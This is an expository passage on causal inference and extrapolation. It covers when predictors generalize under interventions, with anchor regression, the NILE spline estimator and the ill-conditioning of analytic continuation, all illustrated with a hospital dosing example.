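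The causal slope's excess is the squared covariance divided by G² + var ξ_X, so the 0.25 comes from the confounding. With a covariance of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the excess would be at most 0.01. With no confounding, the covariance is zero and the causal slope is optimal for every G. The hospital could then generalize perfectly without knowing what doses the new protocol would produce, so Proposition 4.9 has to assume that the covariance is not zero. I would therefore read the proposition as a mild result when confounding is mild, although its wording ("impossible") is the same for any amount of confounding.

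Knowing the test inputs helps here, whereas it made no difference under Proposition 4.7. If the hospital sees the new doses before predicting the responses, it can calculate their mean and, from that, the best slope. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) make the same point in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* for a linear model with many inputs, where one can tell directly from the test inputs how large a shift to allow for.

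Even rough knowledge of g helps. If the hospital is sure that G lies between 1 and 3, the causal slope's excess could be as high as 0.125, but the excess with d = −0.11 is at most about 0.04.

Adding an intercept to the predictor does not remove the need to know g. Suppose the new protocol uses a single new value of A, under which the mean dose is m. If m is known, a predictor with slope b + 0.5 and intercept −0.5m has risk 0.75 for any m. If a guess m′ replaces m, the risk is 0.75 + 0.25(m − m′)². This is lower than the causal slope's risk of 1 only if the guess is within 1 of m, which is one standard deviation of the noise in the doses.

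### When the causal function is the best choice

Christiansen and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that the causal function is a minimax solution if at least one of the interventions removes confounding.

Changing the protocol never removes confounding, because the doctors still see how ill each patient is. This is why the causal slope was not optimal in the table. The hospital's problem becomes solvable if it also wants to guard against someone setting every dose directly, regardless of severity. The best achievable worst case then rises to 1 for every g, and the causal slope achieves it.

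Very strong interventions have a similar effect. By Proposition 3.2, the causal function is the only minimax solution if F is linear and the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction. In the table, the best d accordingly shrinks towards zero as G grows.

Proposition 3.3 limits how far a better function can be from the causal one. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions under a given intervention, and let σ² be the variance of ξ_Y. The noise can cancel at most σ of that difference, so if D is larger than σ, the other function's error is at least (D − σ)². The causal function's worst-case error is σ², so a function whose worst-case error is no higher must have D at most 2σ. In the slope example, the slopes that do at least as well as the causal one are exactly those with d between −1/(G² + 1) and 0, a range about 0.01 wide at G = 10.

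How much a hospital gains by departing from the causal function depends on how well it judges the interventions. A hospital that prepares for G = 1 chooses d = −0.25 and expects a risk of 0.875. If G turns out to be 10, its risk is 7.06, and it does worse than the causal slope whenever G exceeds √3 (about 1.73). Overestimating G is much safer. A hospital that prepares for 10 when the truth is 1 gains almost nothing, but it still does slightly better than the causal slope. Proposition 3.4 generalizes this asymmetry. A minimax solution for one set of interventions is at least as good as the causal function on any subset of that set, but it can be worse on a set that includes other interventions.

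### Anchor regression, when both functions are linear

By Proposition 4.8, generalizing to interventions on A is possible if the training distribution and the assumptions determine both g at every value A takes before or after the intervention, and f on the support of X and at any new inputs outside it. The proof substitutes the known g into the model, so that a change of protocol becomes a known change in doses and the influence of severity stays the same.

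A linear g meets the condition on g, as long as A varied enough in training. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a method for this case. It splits the prediction error into the part that a linear function of A can predict and the remainder, then penalizes the first part:

$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top \beta)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top \beta)\big)^2\big].$$

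Here P_A replaces a variable with its best linear prediction from A, and Id leaves it unchanged. All variables have mean zero. When γ = 1, the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches the instrumental-variables solution with A as the instrument.

The penalized error equals a worst-case risk, as the case of one input shows. If g(A) = mA, the prediction error is dmA + (dξ_X + ξ_Y). The first term is the part that A predicts, and its mean square in training is d²m²E[A²]. If an intervention replaces mA with a fixed shift t, the first term contributes d²t² and the contribution of the rest is unchanged. If t² can be as large as γm²E[A²], the worst-case risk is γ times the training mean square of the first term, plus the mean square of the rest. This sum is the penalized error that anchor regression minimizes.

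The learner can calculate the error under shifts larger than any in the training data by multiplying a quantity it can measure in training. This works because a linear g shifts the dose X twice as far when A is twice as large. If g is flexible, limiting the size of A does not limit the shift in X.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an example in which A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X = A + H + ε_X, and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. H and the ε terms are independent standard normal variables, and the causal slope is 1. The table gives the expected squared errors when a fixed shift t replaces A in the equation for X.

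| Method | Slope | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's influence first (γ = 0) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression is the minimax solution for shifts up to √5, about 2.24. It remains better than the causal slope until the shift reaches √12, about 3.46. Choosing γ therefore requires deciding how strong a shift to expect, and Proposition 3.4 describes the risk of setting γ too low.

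Econometricians had used the same family of estimators, which they called K-class estimators, since the 1950s to estimate causal slopes from instruments. Jakobsen noticed the connection, and he and Jonas Peters proved that K-class estimators in general are robust to bounded interventions on exogenous variables. Researchers are still extending the method, for instance in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026).

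Some work restricts g instead of f. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) lets f be nonlinear but keeps g linear, citing the impossibility result as the reason g needs a parametric form. This g could also be a linear combination of known functions of A, such as A and A². A nonlinear f needs a separate assumption if the new inputs fall outside the old support. Other methods search for a representation of the inputs on which A acts linearly.

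### Shifts in new directions

Anchor regression can work even when the data do not identify the causal function. Suppose the protocol's recommendation always moves the doses of two drugs by the same amount. In an example with this structure from Gnecco and colleagues, the functions x₁ and 2x₁ − x₂ are both compatible with the data. The hospital cannot tell whether the second drug does nothing or counteracts the first. But if future protocols also move both doses by the same amount, the two functions change equally, so the hospital doesn't need to know which is right.

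Rothenhäusler and colleagues also allow A to affect the response or the hidden variable directly, which would make A an invalid instrument. The guarantee still covers shifts of the kind that A produced in training. These can include shifts in the hidden variable, which the causal slope does not protect against. In one of their examples, where the hidden variable shifts, the causal slope does worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength.

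*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) restates the guarantee with the limit that a larger γ allows stronger interventions only in directions that the observed environments reveal. If a shortage forces the hospital to replace one drug with the other, the doses move in opposite directions, which the guarantee does not cover, so it matters which of the two functions is right.

Kostin and colleagues calculated the lowest worst-case risk that any method can achieve in this situation. They had to assume a limit on the size of the causal coefficients, since otherwise the worst-case risk can be infinite. Even with the limit, the lowest achievable risk grows in proportion to the mean square of the new shifts. The worst-case risk of anchor regression and least squares grows faster, unless there is no relevant confounding in the new directions. When the new shifts are strong, the best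 predictor ignores the new directions. In the example with two drugs, it would give both the same coefficient, so replacing one with the other would not change the prediction.

Another test used gene-activity data from single cells. The methods predicted the activity of 28 genes, each from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression was among the best methods. As the share of test cells with a different gene knocked out rose, anchor regression fell further behind a predictor designed for unseen directions.

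### Interventions that use the hidden variable in a new way

Making every equation linear is still not enough if the interventions are unrestricted. Christiansen and colleagues show this in Proposition 4.2 with the model

$$H=s\,\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=mA+\varepsilon_X+\tfrac{1}{s}H,\qquad Y=bX+\varepsilon_Y+\tfrac{1}{s}H.$$

H can be thought of as the doctor's private severity score, and s as the unknown scale of that score. Since H/s equals ε_H, the scale cancels out of both equations, and the records look the same for every s. If m is not zero, A still identifies the causal slope b.

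Now a new policy sets each patient's dose equal to the severity score, X = H, so the scale s determines how large the doses are. If all the ε terms have variance 1, a predictor with slope error d has an expected squared error of (ds + 1)² + 1. The best choice is d = −1/s, with an error of 1. A hospital that assumes s = 1 will choose d = −1, and if s is actually 10, its error is 82. The causal slope (d = 0) has an error of 2 for every s, so its excess over the best choice is again bounded, while the excess of any other fixed slope grows without limit as s increases.

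This policy changes the form of the confounding without removing it, so it is not well-behaved in the sense defined earlier. The hospital knows how severity influenced doses in the past, but it cannot infer from that what happens when severity influences the dose through a new rule.

### New hospitals and other unseen categories

A can also be a label, such as the hospital that a patient attended, in which case g(a) is the average dose at hospital a. Researchers often face this case when they want a model to work in a new domain, such as when they have data from several hospitals and want to predict for another. Continuity does not constrain the average dose at a new hospital, because labels have no natural order or distance.

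Christiansen and colleagues point out that an unseen category can move X outside its training support. Proposition 4.7 then applies if F is flexible. If f is linear, the slope example applies instead, with the new hospital's average dose as the unknown g(a). If the new patients come from one of the old hospitals but nobody knows which, generalization is possible even if the data do not identify f.

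Labels can be coded as numbers so that g is automatically linear. Gnecco and colleagues use one indicator variable per category, which works if the distributions of X in different categories are shifted copies of one another. However, the coding does not determine where a new hospital will lie, and the guarantee covers only shifts that combine the differences between the observed hospitals' averages. Two hospitals with different average doses of a single drug cover the only possible direction, leaving just the strength of the shift uncertain, but with ten drugs, three hospitals cover at most two of the ten directions.

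Using the hospital's label as an ordinary input does not help with a new hospital either, because the new hospital's label never occurred in training. If f is linear, doses from the new hospital would help even without any responses, because their average is the missing value of g.

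## Function classes that fix the continuation exactly

If F contains only straight lines, the responses to doses between 0 and 1 determine the response to every other dose, because two lines that agree on an interval are the same line. Christiansen and colleagues generalize this property in their Assumption 2, which requires that any two functions in F that agree at every point of the training support agree everywhere. This assumption excludes the competing functions on which Proposition 4.7 relies.

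Generalization to any well-behaved set of interventions on X is possible if F satisfies Assumption 2 and the training distribution identifies f on the support (their Proposition 4.4). To prove this, take any model that produces the same training distribution. Its causal function equals f on the support, because the training distribution identifies f there, and therefore equals f everywhere by Assumption 2.

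If at least one of the interventions removes confounding, the hospital can predict with f, by Proposition 3.1. If all of them preserve confounding, some other function may do better, and the hospital can work out which. It subtracts f(X) from Y to get the noise in the response, and g(A) from X to get the noise in the dose. The joint distribution of the two noises determines what will happen if, say, every dose rises by 1. This calculation gives the function 3x − 1½, which was best for that intervention in the first table of errors.

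Assumption 2 fixes the continuation only if the causal function is also identified on the support. For example, straight lines satisfy the assumption, but without the instrument A, more than one causal slope fits the records.

Neither condition limits how far the new doses are from the old ones. The proposition covers a dose of 1,000 as well as a dose of 1.5, so the test distribution can be arbitrarily far from the training distribution by any usual measure of distance. A method that guards against every distribution within some distance could not give this guarantee, because a distance large enough to include doses of 1,000 would also include distributions in which the drug works quite differently. The causal model lets the doses change but keeps f fixed. However, the guarantee holds only if F contains the true function, and that becomes harder to believe as the doses move further away.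 For example, few doctors would trust a straight line at 1,000 times the usual dose.

Gnecco and colleagues use a weaker form of the assumption, in which functions that agree on the training data need to agree only on the test distributions under consideration. If no future policy will exceed a dose of 2, it doesn't matter whether two functions in F differ at a dose of 3.

### Combinations of known functions

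The most familiar classes that satisfy Assumption 2 consist of weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, such as 1, x and x². Write the list as ν(x) = (ν₁(x), …, ν_k(x)), so that each function in F has the form γᵀν(x) for some vector of weights γ. Suppose two functions in F agree on the support, and let γ now stand for the difference between their weights. Then γᵀν(x) = 0 at every x in the support, and so

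$$0=\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma^\top\nu(X))^2\big]=\gamma^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(X)\nu(X)^\top\big]\,\gamma.$$

If the middle matrix is positive definite, the right side is zero only when γ = 0, which means the two functions are identical.

This rank condition depends on the doses as well as on the list. Suppose the list is x and x². If the doses are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the matrix has entries 1/3, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/5. Its determinant is 1/240, so the condition holds. If the hospital only gave doses of 0 and 1, x and x² would agree on all of its records, and the determinant would be zero. At a dose of 2 the two functions equal 2 and 4, so the records would not determine the response there.

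A class can also satisfy Assumption 2 without being a set of weighted sums. Aguilar and colleagues consider power laws, $ax^\beta$, and exponentials, $ae^{\beta x}$. Taking logarithms turns both into straight lines, in log x for the power law and in x for the exponential, so two exact observations at different inputs determine the whole curve. In one experiment they generated noisy data from x² for inputs between 1 and 2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms had an average error of 3.2% on inputs from 2 to 10. The prediction depends heavily on which family is chosen, because an exponential that matches x² at 1 and 2 is more than 2,000 times as large at x = 10.

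They also tested a power law on real data, using Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. They fitted the logarithms for 1,881 planets orbiting at less than half the Earth–Sun distance, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out. The fitted exponents were 1.493 for distance and −0.493 for mass, against 1.5 and −0.5 in theory, and the error on the more distant planets was 3.8%. This test is weaker than it looks because astronomers usually use the same law to calculate how far an exoplanet is from its star, given its period.

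Analytic functions satisfy Assumption 2 too, although recovering one from noisy data is another matter.

### Periodic functions

If a function repeats at known intervals, its values over one full period determine it everywhere. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of a function with f(x + k) = f(x) for every whole number k. The function can have any shape within a period, so this class is much larger than any class with a fixed list of terms. The observations can come from different periods, as long as together they cover a full one. If a patient's temperature followed an exact daily cycle, measurements from Monday morning and from Tuesday afternoon and night would determine it for Thursday.

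The period has to be known, however. A function observed only between 0 and 1 might repeat every 1, or it might repeat every 2 and take any values between 1 and 2. The class of all periodic functions therefore fails Assumption 2.

Aguilar and colleagues tested the periodic assumption on sin x, with training inputs from −π to π and test inputs from π to 3π. Least squares on sin x and cos x had a test error of 0.0%. A neural network with the same inputs had a test error of 0.3%, while an otherwise identical network that received x itself had a test error of 155.9%, even though both networks fitted the training range about equally well. The network that received sin x and cos x did better because each pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and the training inputs already cover the whole circle, so its test inputs are not outside the support.

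A slightly wrong period can be hard to notice. In another of their benchmarks, with several periodic inputs, a frequency 10% too low raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258, while the error inside the range was 0.004, lower than with the correct frequency.

### Straight lines beyond the support

Christiansen and colleagues propose a class that leaves f flexible where there are data and restricts it only outside. It contains the differentiable functions that continue as straight lines beyond the support. With doses in $[0,1]$, each function can take any smooth shape up to dose 1 and must then follow

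$$f(x)=f(1)+f'(1)\,(x-1).$$

With several inputs, the rule uses the nearest point of the support and the gradient there. The argument requires differentiability because the responses just below dose 1 determine the slope at 1, and a differentiable function has to leave the support with that slope. If F allowed a corner at dose 1, the line beyond it could have any slope and Assumption 2 would fail.

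Economists have used a similar assumption in regression discontinuity studies, which compare people just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose a school tutors every student who scores below 50 on a test. Comparing students with scores near 50 reveals the effect of tutoring at 50, but not at 40. *Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (2025) assumes that the effect is a linear function of the score over some range around the cutoff. The size and slope of the effect at 50 then determine it throughout that range. The paper notes that the assumption may fail in some applications.

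A straight line may also be more plausible after a change of scale. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, transform the input and the response to have the same distribution, and assume that their relation becomes nearly linear at the edge of the data. They derive this from extreme value theory and show it holds for a broad class of models with additive noise. Converting the line back to the original scale generally gives a curve. Their guarantee concerns the range of the sample, which keeps growing as data accumulate, rather than a fixed support.

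### Continuations that come with the software

Pfister and Bühlmann point out that common nonparametric methods implicitly assume a continuation, so many people who predict outside their data have assumed one without deciding to. A regression tree, for instance, divides the doses into intervals and predicts the average training response in each. Every dose above the last dividing point gets the same prediction, so a tree fitted to the hospital's records would predict the same response at doses of 1.5 and 1,000. Random forests average many such trees, so their predictions are also constant beyond the data.

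A random forest's predictions can never leave the range of the training responses (*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, 2019). In that paper's forecasts of corn yields for 2015, a random forest's error was slightly more than 10% higher than linear regression's. Aguilar and colleagues found that the predictions of TabPFN, a newer pretrained model for tabular data, also stayed within the range of the training responses.

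A constant continuation is sometimes deliberate. Buriticá and Engelke mention insurance and fire-risk models that hold the prediction constant above the largest observation, or leave out cases beyond it. *Physics of Eclipsing Binaries. VI. Hot, compact stars* (2026) describes an interpolation program for astronomers that lets the user choose between no value, the value at the nearest grid point, and a linear continuation for points outside its grid. The paper advises against extrapolating if the function is highly nonlinear.

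The choice of function class can affect a prediction more than anything in the data. Suppose the hospital had found that the mean response to dose x was exactly 2x − x²/2 for doses between 0 and 1. Three classes that each contain a function matching this curve over that range give the following predictions.

| Assumed class | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic functions | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
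| Smooth functions with straight tails | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Continuous functions with constant tails | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each class satisfies Assumption 2, so each gives exactly one answer, and at most one of the answers for dose 4 is right. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) makes the same point by fitting a straight line to data from a quadratic function, where the best line is unique but wrong. The paper concludes that a model generalizes only if its class is equivalent to that of the process that generated the data. Proposition 4.4 requires less, since F only has to contain the true function and satisfy Assumption 2.

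### NILE, a method with straight tails

Christiansen and colleagues built NILE ("Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator"), an estimator for the straight-tailed class. It must correct for hidden confounding inside the support and extrapolate outside it.

Let ℓ and u be the smallest and largest doses in the sample. Between them, NILE represents f as a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth, hump-shaped functions made of cubic pieces, each of which is zero outside a short interval. With B(x) for the vector of spline values at x, B′(x) for their slopes and θ for the weights, the assumed function is

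$$f(x;\theta)=\begin{cases} B(\ell)^\top\theta+B'(\ell)^\top\theta\,(x-\ell) & \text{if } x<\ell,\\ B(x)^\top\theta & \text{if } \ell\le x\le u,\\ B(u)^\top\theta+B'(u)^\top\theta\,(x-u) & \text{if } x>u.\end{cases}$$

Estimating θ therefore gives a prediction for every dose. Jakobsen adds that the method does not require linear continuation, since any continuation that the function's behaviour on the support determines would work equally well. For example, deleting the slope terms from the first and third lines would give constant tails.

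The protocol's recommendation A has to correct for confounding, but a single instrument seems too little to determine dozens of weights. The solution is to use several functions of A. Suppose that the effect in the original hospital example were β₁x + β₂x². Among patients with recommendation a, the severity still averages ½, so the mean response is

$$\beta_1\Big(\frac a2+\frac14\Big)+\beta_2\Big(\frac{a^2}{4}+\frac a4+\frac1{12}\Big).$$

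The hospital can plot mean response against recommendation and read β₂ from the curvature, then β₁ from the rest. A and A² thus serve as two instruments. NILE does the same on a larger scale by constructing a second set of B-splines, C(A), with as many members as the first. At the true weights, the prediction errors are unrelated to all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(A)\,(Y-B(X)^\top\theta)\big]=0.$$

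If the matrix $\mathbb{E}[C(A)B(X)^\top]$ has full rank, only the true weights solve this equation.

The obvious estimator would choose θ to make the sample version of the left side as small as possible. With many splines and few patients, this works badly. In the extreme case of as many splines as patients, functions of A can reproduce any pattern of errors, and the estimator reduces to ordinary least squares, confounding included. NILE therefore minimizes a sum of three terms:

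$$\|\mathbf Y-\mathbf B\theta\|^2+\lambda\,\|\mathbf P_\delta(\mathbf Y-\mathbf B\theta)\|^2+\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathbf K\theta.$$

The bold letters collect the values for all patients. The first term is the ordinary squared error. In the second, $\mathbf P_\delta$ replaces the prediction errors with a smooth function of A fitted to them, so this term is large if the recommendation still helps to predict the errors. The third term discourages wiggles by penalizing the total squared curvature of the fitted function between ℓ and u. As in anchor regression, a larger weight on the part of the errors that A predicts moves the estimate from least squares towards the instrumental-variables solution.

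At the true function, the errors average zero at every value of A. NILE uses binary search to find the smallest λ whose estimate passes a test of this condition at the 5% level. Choosing the smallest λ keeps the estimate close to least squares, which usually varies less from sample to sample. If no λ passes, the user can fall back on a standard instrumental-variables estimator. Cross-validation sets the smoothing parameters γ and δ. The algorithm then multiplies γ by 1 + λ so that the curvature penalty grows with the rest of the sum.

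Proposition 5.1 shows that NILE is consistent, meaning that its worst-case risk approaches the lowest possible risk as the sample grows, provided that at least one intervention removes confounding. The proof covers an idealized version in which ℓ, u and the splines are fixed in advance instead of depending on the data. It requires the true function to belong to the assumed class, along with rank conditions and a sufficiently powerful test. In principle the method extends to several inputs, but each added input multiplies the number of splines, and the computation becomes burdensome even for a few inputs.

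### How NILE performed in simulations

Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE with 50 spline functions on samples of n = 200 from the model

$$X=\alpha_A A+\alpha_H H+\alpha_\varepsilon\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=f(X)+0.3H+0.2\varepsilon_Y,$$

where A, H and the ε terms are uniform between −1 and 1 and the squares of the three α weights sum to 1. A larger $\alpha_H$ means stronger confounding. For each setting they drew 100 random functions f, and thus 100 models. They then calculated each method's worst-case risk when an intervention sets X to any fixed value in $[-x,x]$, for x up to 2. In the setting with the strongest confounding, no training input could exceed about 1.39 in size, so the largest interventions were well outside the support. The best achievable risk was the noise variance, about 0.043.

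They compared NILE with the same spline regression at λ = 0, which has straight tails but ignores confounding, and with NPREGIV-1, a nonparametric instrumental-variables method with no rule for extrapolation.

Without confounding, the test selected an average λ of 0.015, and NILE was practically the same as the spline regression. At the two higher levels of confounding, the average rose to 2.412 and 5.136. The regression became increasingly biased, and NILE outperformed it. NPREGIV-1 was slightly more accurate than NILE inside the range of the training data but less accurate under stronger interventions. Surprisingly, NILE also extrapolated better as confounding grew. Christiansen and colleagues suspect that this was a side effect of the heavier smoothing from a larger λ, but they claim no theoretical guarantee.

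The test for λ helps less when A has little influence on X. With $\alpha_A=0$, the recommendation could not reveal the confounding, and NILE matched the spline regression. Falling back to that regression avoids the erratic estimates that instrumental-variables methods often produce with weak instruments, but the bias from confounding remains.

A separate benchmark compared NILE with four other instrumental-variables methods and an ordinary kernel regression on a single nonlinear function, using test points only inside the support. NILE had the lowest error, even when it used half of the data. This is evidence that the splines and the choice of λ work well, but the benchmark did not test extrapolation.

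The main simulations do not test the assumption of straight tails, because Christiansen and colleagues drew the random functions from natural cubic splines, which are straight beyond their outermost knots. They placed those knots at the 5% and 95% quantiles of X, so about 20 of the 200 training points lay on the straight parts and helped reveal their slopes. NILE's advantage over NPREGIV-1 at large x therefore shows how much a correct assumption helps against a method without one.

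In additional runs, the true function curved beyond each outer knot, with a constant curvature drawn at random between −κ and κ, for κ as high as 4. At a curvature of 4, one unit beyond the knot, the function is 2 units from a straight-line continuation, nearly ten times the standard deviation of the noise. NILE's predictions got worse as κ increased, but extrapolating linearly still helped.

This result is encouraging, but the design favours straight lines because upward and downward bends were equally likely, which made the straight continuation right on average. Drug responses often level off at high doses, so the bends would mostly be downward. A straight continuation would then overestimate the response in nearly every case, and the constant continuation of a random forest might well do better.

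## Continuations that are unique but unstable

Assumption 2 helps a hospital that knows f exactly on the support. Real records give f only to within some error, and that error carries over into the continuation. For straight lines, the error stays small. Two lines that stay within 0.001 of each other over all the old doses are still within 0.002 of each other at a dose of 1.5. In other classes that satisfy Assumption 2, the error grows so much that the unique continuation is useless.

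The classic case is analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, which equal a convergent power series near every point. A function of a complex variable only needs to have a derivative at every point of an open region to be analytic there. Such a function is called *holomorphic*.

If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole domain (the *identity theorem*). They have the same derivatives at any point inside the interval, and so the same power series there. A chain of overlapping power series then extends the agreement to the rest of the domain. The domain has to be connected because a function on two separate pieces could be 0 on the first and either 0 or 1 on the second.

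If the hospital knew only that f was analytic on the whole real line, the exact mean responses to every dose between 0 and 0.01 would determine the response to a dose of 1,000. But the theorem needs exact values at infinitely many points. *A note on analytic continuation to Minkowski space* (2026) gives a formula for an analytic function through any finite set of data points. Adding a multiple of a polynomial that is zero at those points gives another such function, so finitely many values do not determine the continuation.

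### A disturbance too small to see

The formulas are simplest if the old doses run from −1 to 1. On this new scale a dose of 0 becomes −1, a dose of 1 stays at 1, 1.25 becomes 1.5, and 1.5 becomes 2. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n is $T_n(x)=\cos(n\arccos x)$ for x between −1 and 1, so it never leaves the range from −1 to 1 there. Beyond 1 it follows

$$T_n(x)=\tfrac12\Big[\big(x+\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^n+\big(x-\sqrt{x^2-1}\big)^n\Big].$$

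At x = 1.5 the first bracket is 2.618 and the second is 0.382. The second term soon becomes negligible, so each further degree multiplies the value by about 2.6.

Suppose the hospital's estimate of f is wrong by 0.001 times $T_n$. The error grows as follows.

| Degree n | Largest error on [−1, 1] | Error at 1.5 | Error at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
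| 10 | 0.001 | 7.6 | 262 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 114,000 | 137 million |

Among polynomials of the same degree that stay within 0.001 of zero on the support, this one gets furthest from zero outside it, so the table gives the worst case for each degree.

The hospital would detect the disturbance with unlimited data, so f is identified, but it would not detect it with realistic data. If the responses vary around their mean with variance 1/12, as before, and the doses are evenly spread, the hospital would need about 670,000 patients to estimate the coefficient of $T_{10}$ with a standard error of 0.0005, even if it knew everything else about f. With fewer patients, it could not reliably tell whether the mean response at 1.5 was 7.6 higher. Identification therefore does not guarantee that a prediction is *stably estimable*, meaning that small errors in f on the support can cause only small errors in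 the prediction.

### What a bound on the function's size repairs

If the degree n has no limit, neither does the magnification. However small an error η the hospital tolerates on the support, $\eta T_n(1.5)$ grows without bound as n increases. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves more generally that, for general regions of the complex plane, knowing an analytic function to within η on one set does not bound its value at a point outside that set.

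Trefethen then adds the assumption that the function's absolute value is at most ½ throughout a region of the complex plane that contains both the data and the new point z. Two such functions that agree to within η on the data differ at z by at most

$$\eta^{\alpha(z)},\qquad 0<\alpha(z)<1.$$

Data accurate to d decimal places determine the function's value at z to αd decimal places. Better data now always improve the prediction, which was not true before, but the improvement is less than proportional. If α is ½, making the prediction 10 times as accurate requires data 100 times as accurate. Trefethen proves that proportional improvement is impossible unless the region fills the whole plane, and calls the problem well-posed but with an infinite condition number.

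The number of correct digits lost depends on the shape of the region where the bound holds. If the data cover a disc of radius 1 and the bound holds on a disc of radius R, then α(z) = 1 − log|z|/log R. With R = 100, half the digits remain at a distance of 10 from the centre. If the bound holds only in a long strip two units wide, with data across one end, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten for every 1.47 units along the strip. Getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π then requires data correct to 45,000 digits. The chain of power series that proves the identity theorem loses even more when used as a numerical method, dividing the number of correct digits by about 26 million over the same distance.

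Trefethen considers the strip more pessimistic than most applications, because functions in practice are usually analytic everywhere except at a few isolated points. Ratios of polynomials can imitate the behaviour near such points. *Applications of AAA rational approximation* (2025) fits such a ratio to 50 computed values of $(2-x)^{-0.4}$ between −1 and 1. At x = −4 it gives 0.4883594, correct to six digits. However, the fit used values with about 16 digits, far more than any clinical record has.

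### How accuracy falls with distance

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, analyzed extrapolation from data on an interval. They assume that f is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1. The sum of the ellipse's two semi-axes is ρ, so it crosses the positive real axis at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. The learner has equally spaced samples of f, each with an error of at most η, and fits a polynomial of degree M by least squares.

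Leaving out constants, the error at a point x between 1 and the edge of the ellipse is about

$$\Big(\frac{g}{\rho}\Big)^M+\eta\,g^M,\qquad g=x+\sqrt{x^2-1}.$$

The first term comes from the part of f that a polynomial of degree M cannot match, and it shrinks as M grows. The second is the error in the data multiplied by $g^M$, where g is the Chebyshev growth factor. The two terms are equal when $ρ^M = 1/η$, and the total is then of order $η^α$ with α = 1 − log g/log ρ. The exponent α falls from 1 at the end of the data to 0 at the edge of the ellipse.

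One of Demanet and Townsend's examples, 1/(1 + x²), is infinite at the imaginary numbers ±i, so its ellipse has ρ = 2.41 and ends at x = 1.41. The formula gives these orders of magnitude.

| x | α | Error if data are accurate to 10⁻³ | Error if data are accurate to 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00000001 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

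The function itself is only 0.37 at x = 1.3, so data accurate to three decimal places are useless there. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other method can do substantially better over the whole class. They construct a function that stays within η of zero on the data and then grows at the rate the formula gives, so no method can distinguish it from zero using those data.

More samples help only if their errors average out. If the errors can be as large as 0.001 and may combine in the worst possible way, about 250 samples are enough in this example, and a million would not improve the guarantee. If the errors are independent and random, the extrapolation converges to f, but balancing the two terms again shows that halving the error at x = 1.2 takes roughly 110 times as many samples, compared with about four times as many inside the interval.

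The size of the ellipse can depend on how the function behaves at doses nobody could give. Many drug responses level off like x/(x + 0.5), which is smooth at every positive dose but infinite at −0.5, or −2 on the new scale. The largest possible ellipse therefore ends at −2 on the left and, by symmetry, at 2 on the right, which is a dose of 1.5. Polynomials fitted to this curve are unreliable from that dose upwards. A hospital that assumed the form x/(x + K) and estimated K would not have this limit.

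### Bounds that add a distance

Machine-learning theory usually assumes much less than analyticity, and its guarantees have a different form. Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}|f-\hat f|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}|f-\hat f|+(L_f+L_{\hat f})\,W_1,$$

where each L is the steepest slope of the function named below it. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs, meaning the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation* (2023) uses the same kind of distance for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input and return another.

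On the original scale, suppose that old doses are uniform between 0 and 1 and every new patient gets 1.5, so probability has to move an average distance of 1. If both functions have slopes of up to 2, the second term is 4, which is more than the mean response of 3 that the hospital wants to predict. More patients at the old doses could bring the first term to zero but would not change the second. Guerra and colleagues reduce the second term by choosing training inputs to suit the expected test inputs, which is possible only for someone who can still decide where to collect data.

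Such bounds can be far too pessimistic for a particular function, but a bound that covers all functions with slopes of up to 2 must keep some term of this kind. Two such functions can match all the records, yet one rises from 2 to 3 between doses 1 and 1.5 while the other falls from 2 to 1. Guaranteeing that the error goes to zero requires a stronger assumption.

### Many inputs of increasing smoothness

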